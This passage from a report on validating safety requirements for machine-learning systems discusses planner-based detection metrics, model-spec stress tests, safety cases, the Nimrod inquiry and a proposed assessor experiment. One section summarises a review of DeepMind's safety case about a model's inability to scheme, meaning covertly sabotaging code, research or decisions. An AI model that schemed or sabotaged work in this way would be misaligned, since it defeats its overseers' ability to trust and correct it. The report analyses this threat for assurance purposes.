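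PKL = Σₜ D(p(xₜ | true objects) ‖ p(xₜ | detected objects)).

Here xₜ is the car's position at time t over the next few seconds, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Missing a parked car far away adds little because it hardly changes the plan, while a phantom car directly ahead adds a lot because it makes the planner predict a stop.

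Philion and colleagues then looked for cases in which PKL and the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard accuracy score, ranked two sets of errors differently by how dangerous they were. Half of the nuScenes score is mean average precision. People recruited online agreed with PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses covering 75 scenes. Some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task, and the survey measured opinions about danger rather than accidents.

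In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) applied PKL to every detector submitted to a public competition and found it only "somewhat correlated" with mean average precision. The two measures therefore rank detectors differently, but this doesn't show which ranking is better.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, argued that a change of plan is a poor measure of danger, because a car can make a wide detour around a cone that isn't there and do no harm, or swerve only slightly and hit a real one. They therefore measured how much an error reduces the planner's preference for the best action over the alternatives. Ten drivers judged which of two scenarios was worse in cases where this measure and another ranked them differently. Their judgments matched this measure 82% of the time when the other was the nuScenes score and 61% of the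 time when it was PKL.

They also followed one detector through 15 rounds of training. Its nuScenes score tended to keep rising, but neither PKL nor their own measure improved significantly after the seventh round, and on both the final version did worse than some earlier ones. If these two measures are right, about half the training raised the nuScenes score without improving the driving.

The best evidence against plan-based scores comes from simulated driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors in the same simulated car, drove each along 36 routes, and correlated several scores with the driving results. The plan-based scores measured how far the planned path moved when the planner received detected objects instead of true ones. A correlation of 1 would mean a score predicted the results perfectly.

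| Score | Correlation with number of collisions | Correlation with overall driving score |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average displacement of the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Displacement of the path's end point | 0.653 | 0.703 |

Average precision predicted collisions even better when Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight, with a correlation of 0.955. This simple adjustment accounts for some of what matters for safety without using a planner.

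The result counts against relying on plan-based scores alone, but less strongly than it seems to. Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL or Li and Yang's measure, and the measure they did use, displacement of the path, is the one Li and Yang had objected to. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each at two stages of training, and all were tested with the same planner. A high correlation also doesn't mean that a requirement based on average precision is safe. Better detectors tend to be better at everything, so almost any sensible score will rank them roughly correctly. A wrong requirement is dangerous in the exceptions, such as when a detector scores well but misses the signs that matter.

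A team can avoid the planner by calculating how hard the car would have to brake. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use elementary mechanics. If a car approaches an object with closing speed v from a distance R, and the car takes a time t to react, the braking it needs when the object's speed is constant is

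a = v² / (2(R − vt)).

A car travelling at 14 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds needs to brake at 2.7 m/s² for a stationary object 40 metres away and at 6.2 m/s² for one 20 metres away. For a missed object, Kaul and colleagues record the hardest braking needed at any moment. For a phantom, which is a detected object that isn't there, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for it. One phantom lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second, although the braking in any single frame was moderate.

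On two large sets of driving data, Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen for danger. Most of the errors that an accuracy requirement counts may therefore have little to do with collisions, though the share depends on the thresholds. Kaul and colleagues intend their measures for finding errors worth investigating, and say these measures don't replace tests of the whole system.

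All these scores take their list of true objects from the labels. If the labels leave out wheelchair users, the "true" plan does not account for them either, and a detector that misses them gets a perfect score. The scores can therefore expose a poor metric but not a wrong label. PKL and similar measures also inherit the planner's mistakes. If a car's planner treated pedestrians away from crosswalks as stationary, missing one of them might barely change the plan. Li and Yang therefore advise teams to verify the planner first and to compare only scores from the same planner.

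These methods produce numbers, so they fit easily into a maturity scale. *EPSM* (2025) combines the safety of object and lane detection into a single score between 0 and 1 for comparing systems, but warns that the score can't guarantee a vehicle's safety. Individual errors are more useful than the score in an assurance argument. If a detector meets its accuracy requirement but makes an error that would force an emergency stop, a reviewer has a specific reason to doubt the requirement.

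### Looking for disagreement between models that pass

If two models meet the same specification but behave differently in a situation that matters, the specification doesn't determine what should happen there. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models in a group did about equally well on the usual test data but differed on new kinds of input, such as eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. The specification gave developers no reason to prefer one model to another.

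Companies that train language models also write plain-language specifications of how the model should behave, which help shape its training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in these documents in the same way. They took a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had language models write requests in which two of them conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

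Twelve leading models of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, answered the requests. The researchers then scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. To measure disagreement, they calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and took the larger of the two, treating 1.5 or more as high. For example, if six models score 5 and six score 2, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5. More than 220,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of them.

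The 70,000 cases are disagreements between models, not contradictions in a specification. Models from different companies follow different documents, so they may disagree even if each document is clear. To connect disagreement with faults in a specification, Zhang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models' answers with OpenAI's published specification. Three language models judged each answer, and it failed if most of them found that it broke the specification or that compliance was unclear.

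| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | At least one of five models fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because if five models give very different answers and none complies, there may be no compliant answer. In some of these cases, the specification contradicted itself. It required models to assume that users had good intentions, but also restricted dangerous information. For a request that might come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, a model broke one of these rules whether it helped or refused.

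The judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of answers and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%, and any two of the three judges agreed about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues treat this as further evidence that the wording is ambiguous, and their examples support that interpretation. In one, the judges differed over whether a science curriculum that leaves out evolution is factually accurate if everything it includes is true. But the low agreement also makes the percentages in the table uncertain. In addition, five models from one company could all fail because of a shared fault in their training.

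Other cases revealed an omission in the specification. In one, a user in a dangerous area wanted instructions for making self-defence tools. All five models refused to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggested legal ways to stay safe. The judges passed all five answers, and the specification had no criterion for how useful a refusal should be.

This method requires less prior knowledge than the others, since nobody has to define an accident or model the rest of the system, but it can't find a mistake that all the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification required them to present views from across the range of opinion. Comparing their responses with the specification revealed this conflict, which a search for disagreement alone would have missed. Similarly, a hundred hospital models trained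 to predict cost could agree closely on which patients to reject. A developer would learn more by changing the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, as well as the random numbers.

A disagreement rate could go into a maturity score, but it depends so much on the scenarios that it would be hard to compare between projects. Zhang and colleagues wrote their scenarios to force difficult choices, so even the 1.1% in the table does not estimate the rate in everyday use. The individual scenarios are more valuable for an assurance argument, because each one shows the specification's writers a decision they left open.

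## Why can an assurance argument leave a wrong requirement in place?

A team that builds an assurance argument has to write down why its requirements are right, but it can do so without anyone seriously questioning them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates this with an argument whose top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. Notes attached to the claim say that "routine use" means use that follows the user's guide, and that "adequately safe" means the risk of every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The team then argues separately for each hazard, covering low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Another note defines the hazards as those listed in the pump's hazard log.

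Each of these notes narrows what the team has to show. If the log omits electric shock from the charger, the team can deal with every hazard in the log and the argument will still look complete. A patient who misreads the user's guide falls outside "routine use", so harm to that patient doesn't count against the claim either. Hawkins writes that a safety case must also show that the team has identified all the hazards, so a full version of the argument would need evidence that the log is complete. But the notes look like definitions, and a reviewer may skip them to get to the claims. The assumption in AMLAS that someone else has already identified the right system requirements is just as easy to overlook.

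### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defined a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Her main objection is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and discount the rest (confirmation bias). Hawkins's summary of her criticisms lists two more. Teams often write the safety case after finishing the design, when it can no longer influence what they build, and some treat it as a document to deliver rather than a way of finding problems.

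The hospital algorithm shows how confirmation bias can leave a wrong requirement in place. A developer who wanted to defend the cost label would have found plenty of true evidence for it, and would have found the evidence against it only by looking for groups whose costs didn't reflect how ill they were. A team also has a strong reason to find its existing target acceptable once it has labelled its data and trained its model, because changing the target means redoing much of that work.

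Supporters of safety cases have accepted much of this. Peter Wilkinson had regulated North Sea oil and gas and helped develop the safety-case rules there. His *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* mostly disputes a different statement in Leveson's paper, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". He objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data don't support her claim. He agrees with her about confirmation bias, and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on challenging the cases that companies submit. For a learned component, that safeguard would depend on the regulator's staff being able to question labels and loss functions as well as the design of the machinery.

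Wilkinson also cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found "good support" for the view that the offshore rules had improved hazard identification. Some companies had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. Vectra's finding is directly relevant to missing requirements, but it is weaker evidence than a count of hazards found with and without the rules, because Vectra reviewed literature on the rules' perceived benefits.

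Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), researchers at York, where much of the work on safety cases began, take a similar position in *Safety Cases*. They reject the premise that teams write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk and concede that there is very little evidence on whether safety cases improve safety. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and reports that researchers have shown it is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a safety case free of this bias.

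*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, disputes that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. It describes companies that present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation certifiers and to safety-case assessors, and reports no systematic bias in the assessments. This is one person's experience, and both kinds of assessor could share the same bias.

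Hawkins proposes that teams writing an argument stop after each level of claims, look for challenges to what they have just written, and deal with them before continuing. Independent reviewers read the case later. For the insulin pump, stopping at each level would give someone a chance to question the hazard log before the team had built three branches of argument on it. The pump is an illustration, so it can't show whether teams that stop in this way find more wrong requirements.

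### The Nimrod inquiry

The failure critics cite most is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct in a bay next to a fuel tank. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger.

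The aircraft's safety case dated from between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's executive summary, which describes what went wrong:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not disclose this to the ministry. The duct fire, hazard H73, was in both groups.
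- The ministry's team failed to read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and later rated H73 as "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

According to Army Technology, the leader of the ministry's team has since said that the explosion was graded "improbable" but should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action.

The Nimrod safety case listed the fatal hazard, H73, but nobody assessed it properly, so nobody derived a requirement from it. This differs from the common description of Nimrod as a case of missed hazards, and from Haddon-Cave's own statement that the safety case "missed the key dangers". Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay. A proper assessment of H73 should have led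 to a requirement for such a system, or for keeping fuel away from the duct.

The inquiry supports Leveson's argument about confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave found a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and this belief reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise. The aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's home base were best placed to contradict that belief, but none of them had helped with the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

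Haddon-Cave also complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at the process rather than the substance. He quoted similar evidence from a former railway inspector to the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London. The inspector said that auditors followed paper trails to check compliance with the accepted safety case, but seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A team makes the same omission when it verifies that a component meets a requirement without validating the requirement.

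Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and thought the armed forces should keep using them, but he recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", writing them in-house and giving operators and maintainers a major role. MAA's *MASSC*, the British military's manual on aircraft safety cases, has a chapter on the pitfalls he described. He thought a Nimrod safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident. He may be right, but an inquiry into one crash can't show how often safety cases fail in this way, or how many accidents they prevent.

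### What careful reviewers notice

QinetiQ's reviewers did not read the reports. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) that even reviewers who read every line can disagree widely about what is wrong with an argument. They collected eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers separately read all three and noted every piece of faulty reasoning they found, then agreed on a combined list.

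The first row of the table concerns a plan to let aircraft in Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The other rows concern a store for radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation and a plan to bring European airspace under a single air traffic organisation. The number of fallacies that both reviewers found can be calculated from the published totals.

| Safety argument | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Combined list |
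|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 3 (one later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Single airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were found by both reviewers, partly because they counted differently. One faulty inference recurred in the vertical separation argument. Reviewer A marked only the first few instances, while reviewer B marked them all. But even excluding every fallacy of that type, the reviewers had none of the remaining 13 in common.

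The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. In the single airspace argument, reviewer B found 4 of the 10 fallacies that reviewer A found, or 40%. If B found 40% of all the fallacies, B's total of 8 implies that there were about 20, which is 6 more than the two reviewers found together. This assumes that all fallacies are equally easy to spot. Some are likely harder, so the true number is probably higher.

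Several of the fallacies concerned requirements. One claim in the vertical separation argument was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four statements supporting it was relevant. The other three said that parts of the training had been specified, which doesn't show that the specification was right. A team could make the same mistake by defending a learned component's accuracy threshold on the grounds that it is in the requirements document.

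In the single airspace argument, both reviewers noticed that nobody had considered what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. The rules might keep aircraft safe within each region and still fail at the boundary. The reviewers found this missing requirement just by reading two pages of diagrams.

A panel of experts chose which scenarios to analyse for the waste store's safety argument. Greenwell and colleagues point out that the argument should have included some of the scenarios the panel rejected, with its reasons. Without them, a reader has to either accept the panel's list or start a new one from scratch.

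Greenwell and colleagues examined the reasoning but did not evaluate the safety of the systems, so nobody knows whether any of these fallacies concealed a real danger. Their final list of 33 common fallacies includes the omission of key evidence, but to notice an omission, a reviewer must know what should be there, which depends more on knowledge of the system than on logic. They left wishful thinking off the list because nobody is likely to state it explicitly in a safety argument. For the same reason, a reviewer with only the finished text will struggle to tell whether its writers looked for evidence against their claims.

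### Searching for defeaters

One remedy is to make the search for contrary evidence part of the method. Hawkins notes that safety-case notations have built since the 1990s on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which already included "rebuttals", the circumstances in which a claim might not be true. In eliminative argumentation, engineers start by listing a claim's defeaters, the reasons to doubt it, and try to eliminate each one with evidence or by changing the design. A defeater may attack the claim itself, the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. The engineers' confidence depends on which doubts remain, not on how much support they have collected.

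For example, the stop-sign car from the earlier simulation travels at 20 metres per second, takes one image per metre starting 80 metres from the sign, and brakes at 4 m/s² after ten detections in a row. The team claims that the car will stop in time if the detector finds each sign in 95% of these images.

| Defeater | What it attacks | The team's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered misses keep the car from getting ten detections in a row | The claim | Brake after ten detections in any twelve images | Eliminated |
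| Braking drops to 3 m/s² on a wet road | The claim | None yet | Open |
| Annotators didn't label signs hidden behind branches, so the tests ignore them | The evidence | Compare the labels with a survey of the roads | Open until the survey is finished |
| The tests were all at 20 metres per second, but the car can go faster | The step from evidence to claim | Keep the car at or below that speed | Eliminated if the limit is enforced |

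The team can rule out the scattered misses as a hazard by calculation. Under the new braking rule, the four misses that the requirement permits can delay braking until no later than the 23rd image, wherever they occur. The car is then 58 metres from the sign and needs 50 metres to stop.

The wet-road case shows that the requirement is wrong. Braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 67 metres to stop, so in the worst case it would pass the sign at about 7 metres per second (16 mph) even though the detector had met its requirement. The car has to detect signs from further away or drive more slowly in the rain. The calculation is simple, but a team that only collected evidence for the 95% figure would have had no reason to do it.

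The method still depends on someone thinking of the defeater. None of the four in the table is about school buses. In the United States, a bus that stops for children swings out a stop sign on an arm, and drivers coming the other way usually have to stop as well. That sign isn't on the car's planned path, so the requirement doesn't cover it, and the car would drive past the bus even if the team eliminated every defeater in the table.

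The share of defeaters that a team has eliminated is also a poor measure of an argument. The team in the example has eliminated two out of four. If it added ten trivial defeaters and eliminated them all, its share would rise to 12 out of 14, but the car would be no safer on a wet road. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of manipulation "defeater hacking", a term that also covers leaving out serious defeaters.

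### Recording defeaters

Gohar and colleagues want to make such manipulation easier to detect by improving how teams record defeaters. The group includes Robyn Lutz, who had traced the Voyager and Galileo software errors. They used 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, such as recording how someone found it and what risk remains after the team has dealt with it. They turned these into a form, the Defeater Card, with sections headed what, why, who, when, where and how. They noticed that several published defeaters were too general to be useful and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." The writer uses the form to explain how the failure would come about and what it would affect.

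The card has been tried on two systems, and twelve more published cards cover others. One of the two examples concerns evidence about a drone that combines radar, camera and radio signals to detect other aircraft. Its safety argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one. When the sensors disagree, because of radar clutter for instance, the drone can switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card's remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which should help with glare but not with radar clutter. A reviewer can see this because the card lists the cause and the remedy side by side.

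In the other example, the requirement is that a DNA circuit must register the order of chemical inputs within set tolerances. The defeater is that the tolerances came from idealised conditions. In the laboratory, the concentrations varied more than the tolerances allowed. A threshold for a learned component could easily have the same fault if its developers derived it from clean images.

In both examples, people had already observed the problem in test flights or in the laboratory. The cards helped explain it and brought out assumptions nobody had written down, but this isn't evidence that filling in cards leads teams to new defeaters. Gohar and colleagues describe their examples as a demonstration of feasibility and leave user studies for later. They did not measure how many defeaters teams find with and without the cards, or how many of those concern requirements.

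Researchers have begun to use language models to suggest defeaters, which might help with the search. Gohar and colleagues advise teams to record which tool they used, because each has its own blind spots, including biases from its training data. A model that reads only the safety argument has the same difficulty as a human reviewer, because the missing hazard isn't in the text.

### A safety case for a language model

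AI developers have started to write safety cases for general-purpose models. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. Requirements are harder to set for these models than for a stop-sign detector. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers in fields such as aerospace check a design against fixed requirements, while developers of large AI models discover what a model can do only after training it.

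DeepMind's safety case is meant to show that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-person review of this safety case that took about four person-months. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents. They found gaps at several points in the argument linking the hazard to the tests.

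The safety case doesn't define the system. It isn't clear whether "the model" includes the tools, memory and other software that people connect to it. The case covers "internal deployment", but this could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A hazard analysis would look very different for each.

DeepMind did consider hazards, namely three threats: that a model might sabotage code, research or decisions. Barrett and colleagues call this a useful starting point, but found no hazard log with causes and severity ratings, no sign of a recognised method and no argument that the list was complete. They searched for routes to severe harm themselves and found some that involve no scheming, such as ordinary unreliability in a model that important services depend on. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was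 misaligned. Read literally, this claim covers such accidents, but the three threats do not.

DeepMind described its evaluations of the model in detail, but did not link them to specific safety requirements or say how much confidence the results had to provide. It also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers had to write their own definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident. Readers therefore can't trace a passing result back to a hazard and judge whether that result is good enough.

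DeepMind may have done some of this work without publishing it. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be too strict for a research paper. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the field, not just DeepMind's work.

Barrett and colleagues credit their structured method, which Bloomfield helped to develop, with bringing these concerns to light, but their own account of the review makes this less certain. Team members noticed many of the problems when they first read the safety case individually, before the structured analysis began, although they had studied the method the week before. How many problems each person noticed then depended on their experience with AI and safety assurance. When looking for missing requirements, the choice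 of reviewer may matter as much as the method they use.

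## Have the two approaches been compared directly, and can they be combined?

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of a maturity scale and an assurance argument on the same learned component with a known error in its requirements. The evidence for each approach comes from separate studies of different systems, often by people who helped develop the method. Research on conventional software comes closer to a direct comparison, because aviation regulators have long relied on a standard that resembles a maturity scale. It sets out the work developers must do, and assessors check that they have done it.

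### Wheel brakes and the aviation standard

Richard Hawkins and three colleagues at York compared assurance cases with this kind of certification in *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013). They described how a team would justify the safety of an aircraft's wheel-brake software under each approach. They concluded that the two can complement each other, because an argument explains how the evidence required by a standard supports a claim of safety. But this was a worked example. They didn't test how many assessors would find an error planted in the requirements, so the study can't show which approach is better at exposing such errors.

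What a standard of this kind leaves out is clearer from work on DO-178C, which developers follow to get approval for software on commercial aircraft. It has 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives hardly any reasons for them. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* (2015), such standards essentially specify only the evidence, and the main novelty of an assurance case is the explicit argument. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit* (2013), began to reconstruct the missing argument for DO-178C, and Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, published the full version. In outline, it has four steps:

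1. A separate safety process has given the software a set of requirements that includes everything safety depends on.
2. The developers have correctly turned these into more detailed software requirements.
3. The program meets the detailed requirements.
4. The program is therefore correct, and so it is acceptably safe.

The objectives deal with steps 2 and 3. Step 1 is an assumption, and step 4 doesn't follow without it. Holloway and Graydon warn that if the software is given bad requirements, developers who follow DO-178C may simply implement them correctly. They also found that no objective directly requires evidence that the software requirements are complete.

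The safety record fits this analysis. Rushby (2016) noted that no aircraft incidents had come from errors in implementing software, but that several had come from faults in software requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a false sensor reading by pushing the nose down, as Boeing had designed it to do. But the good record on implementation doesn't prove that DO-178C works, because careful developers might produce safe software with or without a standard, as Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*.

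Learned components fit this arrangement badly. Holloway and Graydon think DO-178C alone would be a poor guide in fields where software developers write their own requirements. Developers who choose labels and a loss function are writing requirements. But DO-178C has a rule that would help, which is that developers must send any new requirement that arises while they are writing the software back to the safety process for analysis. Under this rule, the developers of the hospital algorithm would have had to refer their choice of cost as the label to someone responsible for patients' safety, provided they recognised that a label is a requirement.

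Anyone can reconstruct the argument behind a maturity scale in the same way. A manager who accepts a model because it scored 3 in every element of PCMM assumes, without saying so, that someone else chose the right output to predict. Graydon and Holloway note that a single researcher can review the text of a standard without access to company records. Such a review can show that a scale has no check for wrong requirements, but not how often good assessors notice them anyway.

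### NASA's reviews of assurance cases

NASA also sponsored research into whether assurance cases work. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) presented twelve examples from different industries and reviewed ways of evaluating such cases. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), by the same researchers, investigated how effective assurance cases are. Habli and colleagues list seven claims from this later review, including that assurance cases organise information better and offer an efficient route to certification. The most relevant claim is that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, which would suggest that they reveal more missing requirements.

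The evidence for these claims is weak. Habli and colleagues point out that the review relied entirely on published literature, very little of it systematic, and on interviews about people's own experience. An engineer who has spent months on a safety case may believe that it was more comprehensive, but usually has no second assessment of the same system to compare it with.

Habli and colleagues also think researchers should ask whether, and in what circumstances, a safety case does more good than other safety activities the same money could pay for, instead of asking whether it does anything at all. They doubt that a company would pay to assure a real system twice. A smaller experiment with prepared material would avoid that cost.

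### An experiment with planted errors

Graydon and Holloway describe experiments in which people inspect program code that contains errors the researchers planted. The same method would work for requirements. For example, a self-driving warehouse truck might use a learned component to detect workers. Researchers could prepare a sound project file for it, with requirements, labelling instructions and test results, and then make four faulty versions, one for each kind of requirement error.

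| Kind of error | Sound file | Faulty file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The detector must find workers in any posture | No requirement covers workers who are kneeling |
| Wrong target | Annotators label people | Annotators label high-visibility vests |
| Unsuitable metric | 95% of frames for each worker | 95% of frames for all workers together |
| Conditions too narrow | Stopping distance for a full truck on a wet floor | Stopping distance for an empty truck on a dry floor |

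In every faulty file, the test results would show that the component had met its requirements. The researchers would prepare similar sets for other machines, so that an assessor never saw two versions of the same project. Each assessor would get six files in random order, four with one error of each kind and two without errors. Nobody would tell the assessors how many files were faulty.

The researchers would randomly assign assessors to use either a maturity scale or an assurance argument, and give everyone the same time per file, including any time spent on hazard analysis. Equal time matters because the method that produced the most requirements in the Stuttgart experiment also took the longest. PCMM excludes requirements by design, so a fairer comparison would use the readiness levels of Lavin and colleagues, which include requirements reviews. The argument group should also use a good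 version of its method, and could follow Hawkins's process of looking for challenges after each level of claims. Hawkins believes that improving the process would help safety cases more than new notations or tools.

To get credit for finding an error, an assessor would have to identify the faulty requirement and explain how the truck could meet it and still hurt someone. A general remark that the requirements might be incomplete would not count. Judges would mark the answers without knowing which method each assessor had used. They would also decide whether any other objection was a false alarm or a real error that the researchers had introduced by accident.

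False alarms could change the result. Suppose that 100 projects in 1,000 have a wrong requirement. One method detects 70% of these and wrongly flags 30% of the sound projects, so it produces 70 correct warnings and 270 false ones. Another detects only 40% but wrongly flags 5% of the sound projects, so it produces 40 correct warnings and 45 false ones. The first method finds more errors, but about four out of five of its warnings are wrong, and developers might start to ignore them.

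### How many assessors the experiment needs

For any one kind of error, each assessor either finds it or doesn't. If p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates of two groups and p̄ is their average, each group needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

assessors. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which is the risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For rates of 40% and 70%, p̄ is 0.55 and the formula gives 42 assessors per group. That is twice as many as took part in the whole Stuttgart experiment.

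Two groups would not be enough to show what the argument contributes. Only the argument group would start from a hazard analysis, so if it found more errors, the whole advantage might come from that. A third group should therefore do a hazard analysis and list its objections to the requirements, without building an argument. These two sets of invented results show the difference it would make:

| Group | Detection rate, first result | Detection rate, second result |
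|---|---|---|
| Maturity scale | 40% | 40% |
| Hazard analysis alone | 68% | 45% |
| Hazard analysis and argument | 70% | 70% |

In both cases, the argument group beats the maturity scale group by 30 percentage points. In the first case, a team could get nearly all the benefit from a hazard analysis. In the second, most of the benefit comes from justifying each requirement. The argument group could also do worse than the third group, because it has to divide its time between two tasks.

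If each file took four hours, the 126 assessors in three groups of 42 would spend about 3,000 hours in total, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The study would still be too small to detect a modest benefit. Distinguishing a rate of 60% for hazard analysis alone from 70% with an argument would require 356 assessors in each group.

Recruiting assessors would be difficult. Graydon and Holloway warn that practising engineers rarely volunteer, that students may not represent them, and that few volunteers would have time to build a full-scale safety argument. They suggest that companies could lend employees to such studies, much as professionals donate time to review technical papers. Language models could also act as assessors at far lower cost, as they do in RAIL. But a hundred runs of the same model are not independent of one another, and the results would apply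 only to assessments by language models.

The files would also have to be realistic. A shared registry of verified safety cases, which Lee and colleagues propose for the oversight of AI systems, could supply material. Even then, the experiment would measure only how well people find errors in other people's work. It would miss any errors that developers avoid because they know they will have to justify their requirements, and any they defend because they want the project to pass.

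### A row for the validity of requirements

Teams can combine the two approaches without waiting for such an experiment. The simplest way is to add a row to a maturity scale for grading whether the requirements are right. The closest published precedent is the customer element in Sandia's fourth-generation PCMM. Hills and colleagues added it partly because customers didn't feel that the assessment needed their involvement. Assessors use this element to grade four things from 0 to 3: the customer's needs, the conditions in which people will use the model, the conditions in which the team will validate it, and a ranked list of the physical effects that matter. At level 0 for needs, the team has defined the customer's needs informally and incompletely. At level 3, it has defined all of them, and the customer has formally agreed that the planned product addresses them.

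A customer's agreement is useful evidence, but the customer may share the team's mistake. A hospital that asked for help finding sick patients could have formally accepted a model that predicted cost, and the model would have reached level 3 for needs. A row about validity would have to grade how thoroughly the team had tested its reasons. The following wording is an illustration, not a published scale:

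| Level | What the team has done |
|---|---|
| 0 | It has not explained why its labels, metrics and thresholds make the system safe |
| 1 | It has linked each of them to a hazard and written down its reasons |
| 2 | It has tested those reasons against something outside the specification, such as a simulated accident or a separate measure of harm, and recorded any conflict |
| 3 | People outside the team have repeated those tests and searched for missing hazards |

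The developers of the hospital algorithm could have reached level 1 by writing that sicker patients usually cost more. To reach level 2, they would have had to compare the algorithm's scores with patients' health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. A project should therefore require at least level 2, even if it scores highly elsewhere.

As in PCMM, a team gets credit for finding a problem even if the problem is still unresolved. The project could have a separate rule against releasing the component while a conflict is open.

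### A hazard analysis before the score

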